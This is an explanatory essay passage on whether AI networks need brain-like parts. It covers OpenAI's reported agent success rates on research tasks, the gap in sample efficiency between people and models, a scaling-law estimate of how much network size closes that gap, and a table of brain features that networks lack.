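OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports how well the company's own AI agents do its research. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out.

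EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives coding agents an estimated success rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. They said the ideas they discussed behind the model GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

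These shortcomings are weak evidence about which parts of the brain a machine needs, because a network may fail at a task either because it lacks something that brains have or because it needs more training, better tools or clearer instructions. The success rate doubled between March and October although, as far as anyone has reported, OpenAI did not add spiking neurons or a cerebellum. The limits are also changing quickly. A report by the evaluation organisation METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

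### Learning from few examples

The best remaining argument that AI lacks something the brain has is that people learn language from over 10,000 times less text than AI models do. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that AI has made much progress in closing this gap in recent years. He thinks companies have mostly widened and improved the training data instead.

Others think that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in a few dozen hours already has more than 15 years' experience of roads, objects and other people, while a new network starts with random connections. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues tested how much people rely on such knowledge by changing a simple video game so that ladders, keys and monsters no longer looked like what they were. People who played the original finished in under two minutes, while a separate group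 who played a version with the main visual cues hidden took more than 20. A learning program they tested on a similar game was hardly affected, because it had never used that knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge was inborn rather than learned in childhood.

Children also take in far more than words. The optic nerves carry roughly 12 million bits of distinct information per second, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12. That is about 15 times the information in the text that the largest openly documented models are trained on. But Byrnes replies that people who are blind from birth, and even people who are deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except where the missing sense matters directly. This is a strong objection to the idea that the amount people see explains human intelligence.

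Size could explain some of the gap, since larger networks need less data. Researchers at DeepMind fitted a formula for this in 2022, and Besiroglu and colleagues corrected its values in 2024. It gives a network's average prediction error as

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

where N is the number of connections and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion connections and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. On this formula, a network with 150 trillion connections, about as many as a brain has synapses, would reach the same error with 1.7 trillion tokens, or about nine times less data. Even an infinitely large network would save only a factor of 11. If the formula holds that far beyond the networks it was fitted to, size alone explains very little of a ten-thousandfold gap. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes that brains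 do better because they combine enormous size with a different way of training, very fast learning on a small and varied set of examples.

Some known methods narrow the gap further. One is to train a network to predict what will happen in its environment, then let it practise on its predictions. In 2024 a program of this kind, EfficientZero V2, learned 26 Atari games from the equivalent of about two hours' play on each, and beat the human score on 15. It scored far below people on some of the others. In *Private Eye*, which requires long exploration before any reward, it scored 100, while people scored about 70,000.

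A network can also get a head start without evolution. In 2026 Lee and colleagues trained one on moving patterns that a computer had generated from simple random rules before training it on any text. It then learned language about 1.5 times as fast as a network without this preparation. Training on the patterns helped more than training on ten times as much ordinary web text, probably because it taught the network to infer a hidden rule from examples.

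The disagreement is now mainly about whether the rest of the gap needs a new idea. Byrnes thinks it does, and points out that nobody can give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years of varied experience in virtual worlds and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. He guesses that the right algorithm would need no more than one gaming graphics card, even for training. Those who disagree expect a combination of known methods to work, though with far more computation. The question is open because nobody has built a general system that learns as efficiently as a person. Learning from few examples may meet Kokotajlo's first condition for jobs where feedback is slow or mistakes are expensive, but it evidently doesn't for mathematics, where a program can check millions of attempts.

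### Which parts are dispensable, and for what

| What the networks lack | What they do without it | What is still uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes, varied cell types and neuromodulators | Write, program and prove theorems | Whether imitating them would save energy or help networks go on learning |
| A cerebellum | The same | Whether an artificial animal could move as well as a real one without a similar structure |
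| A brainstem and hypothalamus with inborn drives | Pursue goals that people set through training and instructions | Whether they can acquire human-like motives |
| The ability to learn from as little data as a child | Use language and do mathematics | Whether they can learn a new job quickly when feedback is scarce |

A network without a cerebellum may still do some of what a cerebellum does. Many neuroscientists think that the cerebellum learns to predict the results of actions and corrects errors in those predictions, and language models are also trained mostly to predict. So networks that prove theorems show that the cerebellum's anatomy isn't necessary for the task, but its computations may still be. The evidence that spikes are unnecessary is clearer, because spikes are a way of sending signals, and the networks send signals as ordinary numbers instead.
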